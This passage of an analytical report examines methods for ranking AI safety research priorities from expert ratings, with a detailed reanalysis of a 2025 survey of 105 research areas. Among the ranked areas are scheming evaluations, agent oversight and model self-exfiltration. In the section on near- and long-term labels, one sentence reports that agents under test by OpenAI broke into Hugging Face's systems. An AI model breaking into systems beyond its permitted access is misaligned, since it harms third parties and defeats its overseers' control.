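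The Plackett–Luce model treats each expert's ranking as partly random. Each item has a positive number, called its worth, and its chance of being ranked first is its worth divided by the total for all items. The model then removes the first item and repeats the calculation for second place, and so on. If model theft, fraud and disinformation have worths of 6, 3 and 1, the chance of that exact order is 6/10 × 3/4, or 45%. The analyst chooses the worths that make the experts' actual rankings most probable. Experts don't have to rank the whole list, so the model suits a survey in which each person sees only a few of a hundred items.

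Worth measures how reliably experts place one item above another, not how much more important it is. If every expert thinks model theft is slightly worse than fraud, model theft gets an enormous worth compared with fraud. All methods that use only order have this limitation. It is serious for a funder because the rankings would look the same whether one research program averts 1% more harm per dollar than another or a hundred times as much.

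These methods also come up against a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more items into one collective ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If every expert puts one item above another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two items depends only on how the experts order those two.
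- No single expert always decides the result.

The Borda count breaks the second condition. Pairwise majority satisfies all three but doesn't always produce a ranking. The theorem doesn't show that every method is equally bad, or that cycles are common in practice. It assumes that the experts provide only rankings. If they give dollar estimates, the analyst can rank the items by their mean estimates. An item that every expert values more than another then always ranks above it, no single expert always decides the result, and the order of two items depends only on the estimates for those two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its second condition lets a rule use only the experts' orderings, while the mean also uses the sizes of their estimates. The median rating has the same advantages on a scale that all the experts read the same way. Arrow's theorem is therefore a reason to ask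 experts for amounts, as long as their answers are comparable.

### Lenient experts and experts who rate only their own field

Some experts rate everything higher than others do. If everyone rates every item, this hardly affects a ranking by means, because a lenient expert raises all the items equally. But it can distort the ranking when experts rate different items. For example, a lenient expert might give fraud a 4 and model theft a 5, while a harsh one gives model theft a 3 and disinformation a 3. Fraud appears to rank above disinformation, 4 to 3. But the lenient expert rated model theft, the one item they share, two points higher than the harsh expert did. Adding two points to the harsh expert's ratings gives disinformation a 5, which puts it ahead of fraud.

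Different ratings of one shared item are weak evidence that one expert is harsher, since the two experts may just disagree about model theft. It is better to have every expert rate the same few items in addition to their own. The analyst can then fit a model in which each rating is the sum of an item effect, an expert effect and an error. Subtracting each expert's average is simpler but riskier, because an expert who has rated only important problems should have a high average.

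Correcting for leniency may not achieve much. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews of 28,573 grant applications from four Norwegian research funders. Reviewers' consistent leniency or strictness accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in how far a score lay from the average for its application. Removing it entirely would have reduced disagreement by about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications.

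Experts who rate only their own field know more about it, but they may also want it to get the money. Li (2013) explains how to tell the two effects apart, using almost 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research. If working in a field makes reviewers better informed, strong applications in that field should gain from having them as reviewers, and weak ones should lose. If it makes them biased, strong and weak applications should gain or lose alike.

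Specialists don't necessarily agree. Hesselberg and colleagues predicted that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject would disagree less than general panel members, but the specialists disagreed about 15% more. The researchers suggest that specialists may notice more issues on which informed people differ. Organizers of a survey of AI safety experts could ask each expert for their field, then publish the ranking with and without the ratings experts gave to work in their own field.

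### How to report uncertainty in a rank

A ranked list makes small differences look definite. Suppose 20 experts rate two items, each item's ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and the means are 3.6 and 3.4. If the two sets of ratings are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 0.32, which is larger than the 0.2 difference between the means.

The bootstrap is a simple way to show how much a ranking depends on which experts took part. The analyst draws a new panel at random from the actual experts, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and ranks the items again. After a few thousand draws, each item has a range of ranks instead of a single one. The analyst can also report how often each item finished above the funding line, which is what the funder needs to know. The bootstrap does not account for errors that all the experts share.

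Items with few ratings tend to collect at the top and bottom of the list by chance, because their means are less precise. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the mean of three ratings has a standard error of 0.58, compared with 0.22 for the mean of 20. This matters in AI surveys, where some items get only a handful of ratings.

The analyst can correct for this if the reliability of a single rating, r, is known. This is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items. The average of n ratings has a reliability of

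R = n · r / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

which is known as the Spearman–Brown formula. Multiplying each item's distance from the overall average by R pulls uncertain items towards the middle. Say that r is 0.2 and the overall average is 3. An item with a mean of 4.4 from three experts moves to 3.6, while one with a mean of 4.0 from 20 experts moves only to 3.8 and takes the lead.

### Whether expert panels agree

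The best evidence on the reliability of expert ratings comes from grant review, where experts score research proposals before anyone knows the results. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement on the applications' quality in either the scores or the written comments. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

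Pier told the University of Wisconsin–Madison that individual reviewers were very consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. All had received the same instructions.

*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) used a larger sample of 412 scientists and 48 NIH proposals. Each scientist reviewed three proposals, so each proposal had about 26 reviews. The NIH normally uses about three reviewers per proposal, which would give a reliability of only 0.2 for overall impact. Reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers for overall impact and 17 for the significance of the research, which is probably the closest criterion to importance on an AI safety survey. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because they could count past grants and publications.

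These figures may make grant review look worse than it is. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee point out in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity* that Pier and colleagues included only high-quality applications. When all the items are similar, reviewers have few real differences to agree on. Erosheva and colleagues examined all 72 applications to a biomedical program, each with three reviewers. The reliability of a single score was 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the statistical method. When they kept only the best applications, reliability was much lower and sometimes zero.

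The Norwegian data fall in between. Hesselberg and colleagues found single-review reliabilities from 0.18 to 0.29, and from 0.50 to 0.65 for the averages that the funders actually used. The Spearman–Brown formula shows what such differences mean for the size of a panel:

| Reliability of one rating | Experts needed for 0.5 | Experts needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08, as Forscher and colleagues' results imply | 12 | 35 |
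| 0.2, near the low end of the Norwegian range | 4 | 12 |
| 0.4, as in the full set of 72 applications | 2 | 5 |

Some studies report much better agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that reviewers for a large European program generally agreed very closely, even before discussing the proposals. *A retrospective analysis of the peer review* later examined 50,727 proposals to the same program. All three reviewers' scores were within 10 points of one another on 25.3% of the proposals, and no two scores were that close on 12.0%.

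Close agreement between reviewers' scores doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking, though. The Norwegian foundation whose reviewers differed least in points also had the lowest reliability, because nearly all its applications got similar scores. A panel that rated every AI problem 4 or 5 would have the same difficulty.

Discussion among reviewers helps less than it seems to. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, because each panel had settled on its own answer. Hesselberg and colleagues warn that authority and group pressure can bring scores together without making them more accurate. Delphi studies try to reduce this problem by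 keeping answers anonymous.

Reviewers also agree least about the top-scoring applications, where a funder most needs agreement. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* used a hypothetical funding cutoff to compare pairs of reviewers. The two reviewers reached the same decision on 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but on only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Their level of expertise made little difference to how often they agreed.

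### Whether high scores predict good research

Researchers have also compared reviewers' scores with later results, because reviewers can agree and still be wrong. The largest test covers more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded from 1980 to 2008. According to the summary in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, grants that scored one standard deviation worse tended to have 15% fewer citations. They also led to fewer high-impact publications (by 19%) and fewer follow-up patents (by 14%). A clear relationship remained after the researchers controlled for each applicant's earlier publications, grants and institution, so reviewers were not just rewarding people with strong records.

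Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, since the NIH seldom funds grants with worse scores today. Within that group, the scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. If one grant were picked at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Scores in the top 2% did predict more citations, but 17% of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile score of zero received no citations.

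The two results are compatible because reviewers can distinguish excellent proposals from poor ones, but not good proposals from slightly better ones. Fang and colleagues suggest that the NIH could identify the top 20% of applications and choose among them by lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council already did this for one of its grant programs.

Both analyses cover only funded grants, so they probably understate the reviewers' skill. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* looked at 39,337 applications, of which the NIH funded 17.4%. Nobody knows what the rest would have produced with NIH money, and the funded projects had often changed since the review. *Does the Committee Peer Review Select the Best Applicants for Funding?* (Bornmann, Wallon and Ledin, 2008) followed both rejected and successful applicants to two European fellowship programs. This avoids looking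 only at successful applicants, but the comparison is confounded because a fellowship can itself improve a researcher's later record.

Averaging may also put unusual ideas at a disadvantage. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, note that funding agencies typically use a simple average of review scores, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. A project that half the experts rate 5 and the other half rate 1 averages 3, the same as one they all consider mediocre. A funder who can tolerate some failures might prefer the first, so the list should show the spread of ratings next to the average.

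### The CHNRI method in health research

The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) is a closer comparison than grant panels, which judge written proposals, or AI safety surveys, which usually ask about broad problems. According to *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, a panel of 15 experts developed the initiative's method over 12 meetings between 2005 and 2007, with funding from the World Bank.

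The organizers first define the health problem, the population, the period and a small set of criteria. Experts then propose research ideas, and the organizers merge similar ones. According to *Ideometrics*, the experts next judge how likely each idea is to meet each criterion. The criteria can include whether research could answer the question, whether it would lead to an affordable treatment, and whether the result could remove a large part of the disease burden.

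An idea's score on each criterion is the average rating from the experts who answered, and its overall score is a weighted average of its criterion scores. *Improving equity in respiratory disease outcomes in Africa using data-driven tools* plans to use this method, with local experts scoring the ideas and other local stakeholders setting the weights. This separates judgments about facts from judgments about values. The project will also report how much the scorers agree.

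A topic can gain places because someone has split it into smaller items, a problem that AI surveys share. Rudan (2016) describes a framework that sorts ideas into description, delivery, development and discovery research, and defines several levels of detail, from broad avenues to single questions. Keeping all ideas at one level makes it harder to gain places by splitting.

But the scoring rule has the same weakness as an agreement scale. Experts rate how likely an idea is to pass a test, such as removing a large part of the disease burden, but not how far it would exceed the threshold. Participation can also be low. In *Global research priorities to accelerate programming to improve early childhood development*, the organizers asked 348 experts for ideas and 74 replied. These 74 may have had stronger opinions, or more at stake, than the rest.

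More than 200 published studies have used CHNRI, which shows that organizations find it practical, but not that the highest-scoring ideas turned out to be the best. Testing that would require following both high-scoring and low-scoring ideas for years and comparing their effects on health.

### How far the evidence applies to AI safety

Expert ratings of AI safety research could be more or less reliable than grant reviews. The problems on an AI safety list probably differ more from one another than proposals for similar medical research do, which should make experts agree more. But grant reviewers read a detailed proposal, while an AI safety expert may see only a title and spend less than a minute on it, which should make them agree less. It is hard to tell which effect is stronger without measuring the reliability of AI safety ratings directly. A survey can do this with little extra work,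 as long as several experts rate each item and the organizers publish the individual answers.

The Spearman–Brown formula also assumes that experts make independent errors. Many AI safety researchers read the same papers, attend the same conferences and depend on the same few funders. If they share a mistaken assumption, adding more of them will make the ranking more stable without making it more accurate. Recruiting experts from other fields, such as security engineering or public health, could expose some of these mistakes but would probably lower the measured agreement among experts.

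The evidence on how well ratings predict outcomes is harder to apply to AI safety. Citations are an imperfect measure of medical research, but they are available within a few years, whereas nobody can count the catastrophes that a safety research program prevented. The closest available test would compare ratings with smaller outcomes specified in the survey in advance, such as whether developers adopt a method or whether it still works on newer models. Until someone runs such a test, a funder has reason to trust a panel's ratings to separate the top of a list from the bottom, but much less reason to trust them to separate the tenth item from the eleventh.

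## The 2025 survey of 105 AI safety research areas

The closest published example of this method in AI safety is the survey that O'Brien and colleagues released in May 2025 through the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They describe it as the first study to rank a comprehensive set of technical research areas by expert judgment. They call the subject "AI reliability and security", but in an abstract for a 2025 machine-learning conference they call it AI safety and security. They published the average ratings and number of raters for every area they ranked, so anyone can redo the calculations under different rules.

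### How the experts rated each area

The list had 105 areas in 20 categories. O'Brien and colleagues started from an existing review of open problems in the safety of large language models (LLMs) and revised it after consulting about 15 experts. They included only technical work, not governance or policy. They then invited 515 researchers, mainly authors of papers they had chosen as examples of each area. Fifty-three took part between December 21, 2024, and March 4, 2025.

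Each expert chose one or more categories that matched their expertise and saw all the areas in those categories. For each area, they rated their agreement with two statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They could also skip an area or answer "I don't know".

The importance statement was that solving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion of economic damage. The tractability statement was that spending about $10 million more on the area within two years would produce "significant, measurable advancements" on those challenges. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's mean importance by its mean tractability to get a "promise" score of at most 25, so that only areas that did well on both would rank highly.

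The two statements don't fit together well because the importance statement assumes that researchers have solved the whole problem, while the tractability statement requires only measurable progress. If $10 million would solve 1% of one problem and half of another, an expert could strongly agree with the tractability statement for both. The 80,000 Hours framework avoids this by using the share of the problem that the extra money would solve. Both statements also use agreement scales, so a 5 may reflect the expert's certainty about the effect rather than its size.

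### The highest-ranked areas

| Area | Promise | Importance | Tractability | Raters on each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 21.25 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3 and 4 |
| CBRN evaluations | 20.22 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 and 3 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 20.19 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 and 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of LLM agents | 19.70 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 and 9 |
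| Cyber evaluations | 19.13 | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4 and 4 |

The top area is forecasting which new abilities models will gain as they get larger. CBRN evaluations test whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. LLM agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

O'Brien and colleagues also listed nine areas with high importance but much lower tractability:

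| Area | Importance | Tractability | Rank by promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 |
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 12 |
| Preventing model self-exfiltration | 4.00 | 2.75 | 58 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 |
| Confidential computing and environment isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |
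| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 52 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 39 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 47 |

Six of the nine are security engineering, much of it meant to protect a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Access control limits who can reach the weights, and confidential computing keeps them hidden inside secure hardware while the model runs. In self-exfiltration, a model copies its own weights elsewhere or leaks information about them. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to reveal the knowledge it contains, and iterated distillation and amplification uses weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones.

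O'Brien and colleagues think that these areas probably need larger programs lasting several years, and that governments are well placed to fund them. They describe the areas as not tractable with $10 million over two years. This overstates the result, because five of the nine areas have a mean rating above 3, the neutral answer, and only access control and self-exfiltration have a mean below 3.

### Two areas below the cut-off

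O'Brien and colleagues published a list of the fifteen most promising areas and say that each had to average at least 4 on both questions. Two of the fifteen fell short on tractability. Safety and emergent behavior when AI agents interact, in 11th place, averaged 3.86, and mechanistic understanding of LLM reasoning, in 12th, averaged 3.50. The full results in their appendix give the same figures, so these are not misprints in the shorter list.

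Applying the rule to the appendix also gives fifteen areas, but two of them are different. These are the 16th area, on transparency and communication protocols, which scored 4.00 and 4.25, and the 19th, on aligning AI with the values of many different people, which scored 4.00 on both. The published list is the fifteen areas with the highest promise scores. O'Brien and colleagues may have used the rule to set the length of the list and then forgotten to use it to choose the areas. Even without the rule, there was no reason to include the 15th area and leave out the 16th, because their ratings are identical.

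### Adding, multiplying or ignoring tractability

Adding the two means instead of multiplying them leaves the same fifteen areas at the top, apart from the tie for the last place. The only one that overtakes another is mechanistic understanding of LLM reasoning, which moves from 12th into a three-way tie for ninth. With I for mean importance and T for mean tractability, the two rules are related like this:

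I × T = ((I + T)² − (I − T)²) / 4

If two areas have the same sum, the one with the larger gap between importance and tractability has the smaller product. The largest gap among the top fifteen is 1.5, which lowers the product by only 0.56.

Leaving out tractability makes a much bigger difference:

| Area | Rank by promise | Rank by sum | Rank by importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 (tied) |
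| CBRN evaluations | 2 | 2 (tied) | 5 (tied) |
| Unmeasured or latent capabilities | 6 | 6 | 16 (tied) |
| Confidential computing | 23 | 19 (tied) | 7 (tied) |
| Weight security | 31 | 28 (tied) | 11 (tied) |
| Supply chain integrity | 41 | 33 (tied) | 7 (tied) |
| Access control | 44 | 36 (tied) | 3 (tied) |

Five of the top fifteen areas change, and four of the five new ones are in security engineering. Whether a funder decides to protect model weights therefore depends mostly on how much importance they give to tractability.

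A separate panel produced a similar pattern. In the AI security agenda by Gekker and colleagues, confidential computing came fourth of 68 projects on importance, and the experts disagreed about it less than about most projects. But it had the lowest cost-effectiveness of the twenty projects with published full scores. The drop from importance to cost-effectiveness is steeper than in the 2025 survey because effort and existing work vary so much between the agenda's projects. In the survey, mean tractability runs only from 2.33 to 4.33, so the highest value is less than twice the lowest, although $10 million could easily buy a hundred times as much progress in one area as in another.

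### Multiplying before or after averaging

O'Brien and colleagues averaged the ratings before multiplying them, and the opposite order can give a different score. If the same experts answer both questions, the two results differ by the covariance, which is positive when the experts who find an area more important also find it more tractable:

mean of (I × T) = mean of I × mean of T + covariance of I and T

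Suppose one expert rates an area 5 for both importance and tractability, and another rates it 1 for both. Both means are 3, so the promise score is 9, but the mean of the experts' products is 13. If one expert instead gave 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and the other gave the reverse, the promise score would still be 9, but the mean of the products would be 5. The promise score is therefore the same whether one expert strongly supports the area or neither expert thinks it is both important and tractable.

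This hardly matters for areas that everyone rated highly. If the same three experts answered both questions on CBRN evaluations, the mean of their products must be between 20.0 and 20.7, close to the published 20.2. It could matter a lot for areas that divided the experts. They disagreed most about building verifiable and robust AI architectures, meaning systems that their designers can prove are safe. That area ranked 45th, with a promise score of 13.06 from twelve raters. Without the individual answers, the published variances only narrow the mean of products to between about 10.5 and 15.6, which would rank the area anywhere from 61st to 24th if the other scores stayed the same.

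### What one rater can change

The three experts who rated the importance of CBRN evaluations must have given two 5s and a 4, because no other three ratings average 4.67. If one of them had given one point less, the area's promise score would have been 18.78 and it would have ranked fifth instead of second. If the expert who gave a 4 had given a 5, it would have ranked first with 21.67.

Many other areas had few raters too. The survey produced 546 assessments, an average of 5.2 per area, and four of the top five areas had at most four raters on either question. Eight ranked areas had only three importance ratings. They ranked 1st, 2nd, 12th, 68th, 70th, 74th, 75th and 76th out of 76, all far from the middle, as one would expect if chance had pushed the areas with the fewest ratings toward the ends.

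The Spearman–Brown correction, which pulls uncertain means toward the overall average, reduces this effect. The averages across all 76 areas are 3.82 for importance and 3.53 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the reliability of a single rating, so the table assumes 0.2, a value near the low end for Norwegian grant reviews:

| Area | Importance raters | Published rank | Corrected rank |
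|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of LLM agents | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Unmeasured or latent capabilities | 16 | 6 | 2 |
| Emergence and scaling | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Evaluating deception and scheming | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 14 | 14 | 5 |
| CBRN evaluations | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Cyber evaluations | 4 | 5 | 9 |

If the reliability is 0.4 instead, oversight of LLM agents still ranks first, but only just ahead of emergence and scaling. Oversight looks like the safer choice for a funder who can fund only one area, because nine experts rated it and largely agreed.

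### The areas that dropped out

O'Brien and colleagues left 29 of the 105 areas out of the ranking because each had fewer than three ratings on at least one question. Twenty-four of these make up five whole categories: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and the safety of systems other than LLMs. Four of the others concern how models learn and scale. The last is the evaluation of automated AI research and development, which tests how well AI systems can do AI research.

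Privacy and fairness are missing from the ranking because too few experts chose those categories, even after O'Brien and colleagues invited 45 more researchers in February 2025 to fill gaps. It was sensible not to rank an area on one or two opinions, but readers could mistake the omission for a low rating. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the large share of machine-learning academics may have skewed the answers toward topics popular in that field.

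Some of the areas that dropped out have since become more pressing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations. It lists the oversight of automated AI development as a priority, along with work on AI-generated sexual abuse images and harm to users' mental health. The 2025 ranking did not include the evaluation of automated AI research, so a funder who used it as a complete list would have missed that area.

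The original list was incomplete too. Respondents suggested 16 research directions that it had left out.

### An earlier survey with more ratings per item

O'Brien and colleagues modeled their method partly on a survey that Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In April and May 2023, 51 of 92 invited experts rated their agreement with 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do.

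The two surveys had almost the same number of respondents, but Schuett and colleagues collected 2,285 ratings, or about 46 per statement, while O'Brien and colleagues averaged 5.2 per research area. Schuett and colleagues got nearly nine times as many per item because their list was half as long, every respondent saw all of it, and 30 of the statements required an answer. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes.

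The experts agreed with nearly everything. They expressed disagreement in only 4.5% of their ratings, and the five most popular practices averaged 1.8 or 1.9 on a scale from −2 to 2. Those averages support the claim that companies should do all five, but they are too close together to show which should come first. The experts also didn't have to weigh the practices against a budget.

O'Brien and colleagues say their results corroborate the earlier finding that evaluations of dangerous capabilities are promising. The support is weaker than it sounds, because the experts in 2023 said that companies should run such tests. Someone could agree with that and still think extra research money would do more good elsewhere.

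Schuett and colleagues also found that staff at AI companies agreed more strongly with the survey's statements than academics, with average ratings of 1.54 and 1.16. In the 2025 survey, different groups of experts rated different categories, so a similar difference in leniency could have raised or lowered the scores of a whole category. Adding that difference of 0.38 to an importance rating raises a promise score near the top by about 1.6, roughly the gap between second and sixth place.

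The 2023 coding would also have been a bad choice for a score that multiplies two means. If O'Brien and colleagues had numbered the five answers from −2 to 2, the area in last place would have risen to 30th, because both its means would have been negative and their product positive.

### Which patterns hold up

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They had hoped for more respondents, the ratings were unevenly spread, and experts may have favored their own research. They also say the $10 million and two-year limits put slow or expensive work at a disadvantage. They ask readers to treat the results as directional and as one piece of evidence among many.

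They argue that the results are still worth publishing because the broad patterns are useful even if single ranks are not. The main pattern is that practical evaluation and monitoring ranked high and theory ranked low. The areas with the most raters support the first half of this pattern. All five areas with at least 14 importance ratings ranked in the top 25. Four were about evaluation, and the fifth was about studying misalignment in simplified models. But the experts who rated these areas had chosen to work in them, so the high ratings may partly reflect enthusiasm for their own field.

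The evidence that experts rate theory low varies in quality. O'Brien and colleagues give three examples of low-ranked theoretical work, in 74th, 75th and 76th place, all about why neural networks learn as well as they do. Each had only three raters, probably the same three people, since all three areas belong to one category. The category on the theoretical foundations of safe AI provides better evidence. Its six areas had at least ten raters on each question and ranked between 45th and 72nd. Those experts had also chosen their own field, so favoritism toward it can't explain the low ratings.

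O'Brien and colleagues also emphasize that 52 of the 53 experts rated at least one area 4 or 5 for both importance and tractability, which they call a strong signal for funders. But the experts rated about ten areas each, on average, in fields they had picked themselves. Only one of those areas had to score well on both questions, so it would have been surprising if many experts had found nothing worth funding.

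### Use of the ranking since 2025

O'Brien and colleagues advise funders with under $10 million and a two-year horizon to support evaluations of dangerous capabilities, tools for overseeing AI, and work on systems of many agents. They also want Congress and agencies such as the National Science Foundation to consider funding the top areas directly. IAPS cited the survey in its recommendations for the US government's 2025 National AI R&D Strategic Plan. No funder appears to have said publicly that it used the ranking to allocate money.

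O'Brien and colleagues wanted to update the survey continuously, because new issues such as reasoning models had already come up by the time they published. No repeat seems to have been published yet. The later studies use different lists and questions, so they can't show whether the same areas would rank highest again. Gekker and colleagues asked about security projects and used a different formula. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists urgent priorities in each policy area but doesn't score them.

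Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about the risks but not about how to reduce them. They suggest a separate Delphi study in which experts would rate possible remedies for effectiveness and tractability. If the panel were anywhere near as large, and the list short enough for everyone to rate, each remedy could have far more than three raters.

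## Comparing near-term and long-term items

A likelihood rating means nothing unless the question states a period. If a harm has a 2% chance of occurring in any one year, the chance that it occurs at least once is 9.6% over five years and 45.5% over thirty. Two experts who answer "about 10%" and "about 45%" may agree completely about the harm and simply have different periods in mind. For a constant yearly chance *q*, the formula is:

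chance over *n* years = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Many harms on an AI safety list depend on systems that nobody has built yet, so their yearly chance isn't constant. Suppose one invented harm has a 2% chance in every year from now on, while another can't occur for five years and then has a 10% chance each year:

| | Over 5 years | Over 15 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady harm | 9.6% | 26.1% | 45.5% |
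| Delayed harm | 0% | 65.1% | 92.8% |

If a survey asks about the next five years, as Saeri and colleagues did, the delayed harm scores zero. If the period is seven years or longer, it is the more likely of the two harms. A survey designer who chooses five years instead of fifteen therefore reverses their ranking.

An analyst can convert an answer from one period to another only if the yearly chance is constant. A 20% chance over five years is then 4.4% a year, or 74% over thirty years. This conversion fails for the delayed harm, because it would turn a five-year answer of zero into zero for every period.

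For harms that can happen repeatedly, experts should be asked how many times they expect the harm to occur, not just how likely it is. A harm with a 50% chance each year is almost certain to occur at least once in thirty years, but it would occur about fifteen times on average. A likelihood rating can't go above 100%, so it would leave out most of that damage.

The benefit of research also covers a limited or long period. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) discusses common errors in valuing work against existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its whole future. One is to consider cumulative risk over the entire future when the work reduces risk in only one period. A program that halves the yearly chance of the steady harm for five years lowers the thirty-year chance from 45.5% to 42.6%. If the effect lasted all thirty years, the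 chance would fall to 26.0%. A safeguard that works only on current models may be closer to the five-year case.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

Researchers often sort problems into "near-term" ones, such as biased algorithms, and "long-term" ones, such as losing control of a superhuman AI, without saying how many years they mean. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the two labels mix four different spectrums. The last column below adds where each would belong in a rating survey.

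| Dimension | "Near-term" end | "Long-term" end | Place in a survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Today's AI systems | Much more advanced systems | The description of the item |
| Impacts | Immediate effects on society | Effects much further in the future | The period of the question |
| Certainty | Fairly certain and well understood | Uncertain and speculative | The likelihood rating |
| Extremity | Harms of any size | Very large harms | The consequence rating |

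An item can be at the near end on one dimension and the far end on another. For instance, Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from today's algorithms could have lasting, irreversible effects on inequality. They focus most of their own research on the later effects of current or slightly better systems, because others have neglected this area. They also think having only two labels may have led the field to overlook effects that fall in between.

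A label can distort ratings if experts respond to it instead of to the item. Experts might rate a "long-term" item as less likely because the label sounds speculative, and as more consequential because it sounds extreme. The label can also obscure why an expert has a low opinion of an item. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret this as doubt that anyone can work productively on the problem yet, which in a survey would be a judgment about tractability.

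Prunkl and Whittlestone give another example of people talking past each other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom claimed that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed this by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI any time soon, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men disagree more about how important and tractable it is to work on the risk today, which a survey could measure directly.

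The labels also go out of date. AI systems acting outside their makers' control once counted as a distant concern, but in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Even when two problems are decades apart, the same work may help with both. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that the research directions, policies and collaborations people develop now could strongly affect long-term outcomes. People who work on immediate problems could also use the forecasting and contingency planning of those who look further ahead.

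As with the tool for finding software flaws, splitting such work into separate items makes it look like a worse investment than it is. Suppose a $10 million program to monitor AI agents would prevent $20 million of fraud in the next five years and $30 million of damage from more capable agents later. If the program is listed as two items, each carrying the full cost, they avert $2 and $3 of harm per dollar, and both rank below a rival program that averts $4. If it is listed as one item with both benefits, it averts $5 per dollar and ranks above the rival. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh give a reason to look for such overlaps, but the size of the overlap will vary by item, so someone has to estimate it.

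### Adjustments for a fair comparison

To compare a near-term item with a long-term one, the funder first needs to judge both over the same period, which should be long enough to include the harms that matter for each. Asking experts about several periods, such as five, fifteen and thirty years, shows when they expect a harm to become possible. However, experts know less about later years, and a thirty-year answer may be little more than a guess.

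#### The time research takes

Research prevents only the harm that would occur after it is finished. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord compares some research to building a skyscraper, where each story has to be finished before work on the next can begin. Doubling the staff does not halve the time, so research with many sequential steps has to start early. Ord calls this serial depth and says it is the consideration he is least certain of. It isn't clear how many years ahead the work must start, and the business examples he knew of suggested a couple of years at most.

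Ord also gives a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may discover that another kind mattered more, that regulation would have worked better, or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specialized research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

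Some early work avoids this problem because it remains useful whatever the threat turns out to be. Ord's examples are training people, raising money, building a movement, and working out which direction to take, and he suggests that such work could be worth ten times as much if done early. A list of only technical research areas leaves out most of this work. Ord's advice also depended on the date. When he wrote, surveyed experts put even odds on human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, and he expected specialized research to become more valuable as the danger came closer.

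#### Discounting

Many funders give less weight to harm in the distant future, which economists call discounting. At a rate of 3% a year, a harm thirty years away counts for 41% as much as the same harm today. But a discount rate often combines two things that a funder should consider separately.

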